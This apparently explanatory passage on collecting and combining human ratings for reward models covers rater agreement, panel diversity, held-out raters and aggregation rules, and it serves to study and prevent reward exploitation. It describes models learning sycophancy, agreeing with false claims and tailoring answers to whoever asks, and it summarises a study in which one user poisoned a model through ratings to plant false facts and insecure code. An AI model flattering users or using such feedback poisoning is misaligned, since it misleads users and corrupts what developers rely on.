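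High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, because c combines correctness with shared appeal. Raters who all believe the same confident falsehood agree perfectly. Agreement among AI judges also doesn't show that they are independent. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean they share the same biases.

Developers can also raise measured agreement by discarding the ratings that differ most. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues had first kept only the three closest ratings for each item and dropped items where even those three were far apart. Suppose five raters score a pair −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The closest three are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a preference for the second answer, although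 two of the five raters preferred the first.

This kind of filter removes noise and unusual tastes. It can also remove evidence of a factual error if the rater who gave −3 was the only one to notice an invented fact. Sending disputed items to a specialist would avoid that loss but cost more.

Most items don't need several judgements, because a reward model applies what it learns from one item to others. In a toy example from *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a reward model that scores each answer can use every comparison in which that answer appears. A method that learns each pair separately has only the few judgements of that pair, so it can make larger errors, which training can then exploit. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to collect one judgement on most items and ten or more on a sample, since only repeated judgements of the same item show how much raters disagree.

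### How size and variety reduce the influence of personal tastes

When raters' tastes are independent, averaging over m raters leaves a variance of var(G)/m that training can exploit. The first three rows of the table apply this to the worked example, with the best of 16 answers selected. The third column shows how much more the panel approves of the selected answers than other people do.

| Panel | Variance left from tastes | Panel's extra approval | Rise in correctness |
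|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 0.250 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 5 independent raters | 0.050 | 0.07 | 1.36 |
| 50 independent raters | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.38 |
| 10 raters from 10 groups | 0.025 | 0.03 | 1.37 |
| 50 raters from one group | 0.128 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

Using five raters removes four-fifths of the problem of individual tastes, and using fifty removes nearly all of it. Correctness improves only a little, because those tastes were a small part of approval to begin with.

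The last two rows assume that people in the same group share half the variance of G, for example because they all distrust doctors. Averaging over fifty members of one group reduces the variance from their individual quirks but not the variance they share, which leaves 0.125 + 0.125/50, or about 0.128. That is about the same as with two independent raters. Averaging over ten people from ten different groups reduces both parts, which leaves 0.25/10, or 0.025. Fifty raters from one group do worse than ten from different groups whenever members of a group share more than about 8% of the variance.

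Real people's tastes follow demographic groups only loosely. Ali and colleagues found that agreement among people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also trained models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, while training on everybody's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. Replacing an all-male panel with an all-female one therefore changed toxicity about a seventh as much as training on everybody's ratings did. The experiment covered only gender-related prompts, and another language model scored the results.

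A panel that matches the census may still be too uniform in the attitudes that affect their ratings. For medical questions, a developer would do better to recruit people who differ in how much they trust doctors than to rely on age and sex to produce that difference.

Varied raters also need varied answers to judge. In the research behind Community Alignment, 21 language models answered everyday prompts. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model's set of four answers included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. A rater with the missing values could only choose the least unsuitable answer. Asking one model to write four answers reflecting different values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that put security first from 30% to 53%. This increases the variance of G among the candidates,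 which helps a developer see where people disagree. It also gives a model more opportunity to learn to tailor its answers to a rater, if training can identify the rater.

Simulated raters are a poor way to add variety. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested language models that were told to rate texts as members of particular groups would. The instruction mostly pushed all the ratings up or down. For politeness, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the real group differed from the average.

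### Raters who can check an answer

A larger or more varied pool of raters doesn't help when an error appeals to everyone. If raters notice only half of what makes an answer correct, correctness counts half as much towards their approval, and selection with 50 independent raters raises correctness by 0.93 instead of 1.38. Using 50 such raters instead of one adds only 0.11 to the gain. Five raters who notice everything would raise correctness by 1.36.

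These numbers depend on the illustrative variances, but the direction of the result does not. Once a panel has a few dozen varied members, spending money to help them find errors will improve accuracy more than spending it on more raters of the same kind.

HelpSteer3-Preference required raters of science and mathematics answers to have a relevant degree, and raters of code to have experience as software engineers. The researchers encouraged raters to search the web to check claims but did not let them use language models. Raters also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Reward models trained on the data scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. The improvement can't be credited to expertise alone, since the dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessors.

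A thousand hours of rating yields 20,000 judgements at three minutes each, or 4,000 at fifteen minutes, which gives raters more time to check. The gain from additional comparisons shrinks quickly, so the 4,000 longer judgements are probably better for factual questions. For a poem or a letter of condolence, where there is little to check, quick judgements from many people make more sense. A developer can sort prompts by how much there is to check and send each kind to a different pool.

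Time and expertise may still not be enough when a model knows more than any available rater. Giving raters checked quotations, a tool that runs code or an opposing argument also makes errors easier to see.

### A test with held-out raters

A developer can't tell from the training raters' approval alone whether a model's answers have become more appealing to people in general or only to those raters. They can find out by recruiting held-out raters, whose judgements aren't used in training, and showing both groups answers from the model before and after training. They need to measure correctness separately, for example by using questions with known answers or asking specialists who have enough time to check.

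| Training raters' approval | Held-out raters' approval | Correctness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises as much | Rises | Better answers, perhaps with some shared appeal |
| Rises | Rises as much | Stays flat or falls | Shared appeal |
| Rises | Rises much less | Rises, stays flat or falls | Tastes of the training raters |
| Rises | Rises for their own prompts, but less for strangers' prompts | Rises, stays flat or falls | Tailoring to the prompt's author |

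The last pattern is easy to miss because a model that has learned to agree with whoever is asking will also please held-out raters if they write their own prompts. To detect it, the developer needs both the prompt's author and another rater to judge the same answer. How much higher the author rates the answer measures all tailoring to the author, including useful tailoring. Specialists can then check whether the answers that authors rated higher than other raters did were also less accurate.

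Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a version of the test for InstructGPT. They predicted the choices of contractors left out of training, and also hired a separate group that produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did. Truthfulness had also risen, so the result fits the first row. It is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals. However, the new raters may have shared tastes with the first group because they came from the same vendors, though they didn't take the screening test. They also judged other people's prompts, so the test could not detect whether the model tailored its answers to the person who wrote the prompt.

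A better test would draw the second pool from a different country, vendor or profession. A developer would also need about 3,800 comparisons from each pool to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a win rate of 70% among training raters from one of 67% among held-out raters. That is too few if a few people supply them all, because judgements by the same person resemble one another.

Averages can also hide the raters whom a model can game. If 2% of people would reward harmful encouragement, a pool of 500 held-out raters would contain about ten of them. The developer should look for individual raters whose approval rose while the answers they were shown became less accurate or less safe, and then recruit more people like them to see whether the pattern holds.

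Anyone with access to individual judgements can run part of this test on existing data by training a reward model on some raters and testing it on the others. Many datasets don't allow this; Anthropic's 2022 data, for example, don't identify who made each comparison. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing every rater's judgement, and notes that HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, at first gave only average ratings and later added the individual ones.

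### Separating the author of a prompt from its judge

Having a stranger judge each answer affects the part of G that a prompt reveals. In the earlier example of sycophancy, prompt authors preferred agreement in 56% of comparisons, and strong training raised a model's rate of agreeing with false claims from 20% to 74%. If strangers, who don't care whether the author feels vindicated, judge half the comparisons and choose agreement 50% of the time, the overall preference for agreement falls to 53%, and the same training raises the model's rate only to 45%. If strangers judge all the comparisons, the rate stays at 20%.

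This works only if strangers judge the answer for themselves instead of guessing what the author would like. Some of them will share the author's opinions, so the pool should include people who don't.

The drawback of using strangers as raters is that they can misunderstand what the prompt's author needed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own contractors, who saw only the prompt. If the author mentions having kidney disease, a competent stranger can reward advice that takes it into account. But if the author has already tried cutting down on salt and doesn't mention it, only the author will know that advice to do so is useless.

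A stricter measure is to remove cues from the prompt before the model sees it. Deleting "I don't trust the pills that doctors hand out" would remove the model's reason to promise that garlic will work instead. But it would also remove the reason to ask whether the person had suffered side effects, or to explain which changes in diet are worth trying first. Removing the mention of kidney disease would be dangerous. So a developer should remove only cues that don't affect the right answer, and it is often hard to tell which those are.

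Dividing the work between judges costs less. The author can rate clarity, tone and length, while someone else with access to sources rates accuracy. The model can then learn that one reader likes bullet points and another wants a fuller explanation, without being rewarded more for telling either of them something false. This also suits products that learn from users' thumbs-up ratings, where the company can't choose the raters but can decide which qualities to train with their ratings.

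A developer can run a cheaper check without raters by taking a factual prompt, reversing the opinion stated in it and comparing the model's answers to both versions. The tone may reasonably change, but the recommended treatment for a blood pressure of 150 over 95 should not depend on whether the person trusts doctors.

### Ways of combining judgements

When raters disagree, the method of combining their judgements determines which answer training favours. Suppose 40% of raters trust doctors and 60% don't, and both groups rate the three blood pressure answers out of 10. The last column gives the chance that a random rater prefers each answer over another, averaged across the other two.

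| Answer | Trusting 40% | Distrustful 60% | Average | Lower rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 5 | 20% |
| Echoing | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 1 | 60% |
| Authoritative but false | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 6 | 70% |

If the model produces only the correct and echoing answers, the correct answer has the higher average rating, but 60% of raters prefer the echoing one. Ordinary preference training would favour the echoing answer, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. If the model also produces the authoritative answer, that answer wins under every rule, because it has the highest average rating, the highest minimum rating and the most comparisons won. No way of combining these raters' judgements would reveal that it is false.

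Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with plenty of data and randomly chosen pairs, ordinary preference training ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This matches ranking by average approval if raters' differences from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. It can go wrong when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. In one of their examples, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although the poorer students lose far more than the others gain.

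The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average approval from comparisons alone. It helps to ask raters how much better one answer is than another, because this records the strength of their preference. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by 22% more when they trained models on five-point toxicity ratings than when they used yes-or-no ratings.

Another weakness of the Borda count is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the table, the distrustful group prefers the authoritative answer to the correct one. If its members claimed the opposite, the authoritative answer would win 40% of its comparisons instead of 70%, and their favourite, the echoing answer, would come first with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

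**Averaging.** Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters, with about three per answer. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Raters disagreed on 85% of answers, so the last method threw most of the data away, which may explain its poor result. The comparison between averaging and using one rater is fairer, because both give one label per answer. Averaging did much better, as we would expect if it cancels some of the raters' noise and personal tastes.

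**Protecting the worst-off group.** In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed sorting raters into groups by their preferences, learning a reward model for each group, and training the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group fares worst. They proved that the smaller a group is and the more its preferences differ from those of other groups, the worse a single reward model fits it. In their example, the majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews without regard to length.

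This rule acts on the tastes that groups share. When everybody gets the same answer, it prevents a model from pleasing one group at another's expense. But if the model can tell the groups apart, the rule can greatly increase the reward for exploiting the minority it is meant to protect. In the earlier example, targeting the gameable 2% raised the average rating by only 0.10 but raised the lowest group's rating from 4 to 7. *MPO* (2025) objects to the method on practical grounds and proposes mixing preferences after training instead.

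**Modelling disagreement.** A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's data, which mix judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and then ranked answers by the bottom of their predicted range. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. Ranking by the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

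In the table, caution would count against the echoing answer, whose ratings range from 1 to 8, but not against the authoritative one. Caution works only if people who disagree rate answers to the same prompt. If the people who complain about pills in their own prompts also rate the answers, nearly all the ratings for those prompts will be high, and there will be no disagreement to trigger caution.

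Jury learning goes further by predicting each rater's verdict separately. The developer then chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, such as six patients and six doctors, and uses its combined verdict. This makes explicit whose tastes count, and Ali and colleagues cite it as a way to recover minority views that majority voting loses. But a model that can predict each person's verdict can also be used to tailor answers to that person, so a developer should use it to score answers for the whole jury and not for the person asking.

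**Agreement across opposed groups.** Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its basic model closely resembles the equation for approval:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

An algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the last term accounts for most of the difference, and the note's estimated general helpfulness stays low. General helpfulness corresponds to T + S, and the last term corresponds to the part of G that follows the main division between raters.

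A reward based on general helpfulness would give the echoing answer little credit but, like caution, it requires people on both sides to judge the same answer. It would also penalise truths that one side rejects. For example, if an answer needed at least 6 out of 10 from each group in the table, the correct answer would fail and the authoritative falsehood would pass. This reward therefore suits questions of opinion and tone better than questions of fact, unless raters on both sides can check the sources.

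### When a few people supply the feedback

If one person in a pool of 1,000 supplies 10% of the judgements and the rest contribute equally, individual tastes cancel out only about as well as they would among 92 raters who contributed equally. This effective number of raters may be much smaller for a particular subject. It is one for any question that only one person rates, even if the product has millions of users.

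Someone could exploit this deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed, in experiments with small language models, that a single user could plant false information that the model then repeated to everybody. The user could only write prompts and rate the model's own answers. The false information included invented facts and fake financial news, and the same approach made the model write less secure code. The model's general abilities did not suffer, so ordinary tests would not have detected the problem. The experiments don't show how well this would work against a commercial system, whose developer may filter feedback before training on it.

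A larger pool is only a partial defence, because the other users' ratings mostly concern other subjects. Hillel and colleagues also cite research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. Limiting how much any account can contribute would help, as would requiring approval from several unconnected people before training rewards a new factual claim. Neither would stop a coordinated group or a popular misconception. To catch those, the company has to check whether claims are true, and it can start with claims that appear in highly rated answers but were absent from the previous model's answers.
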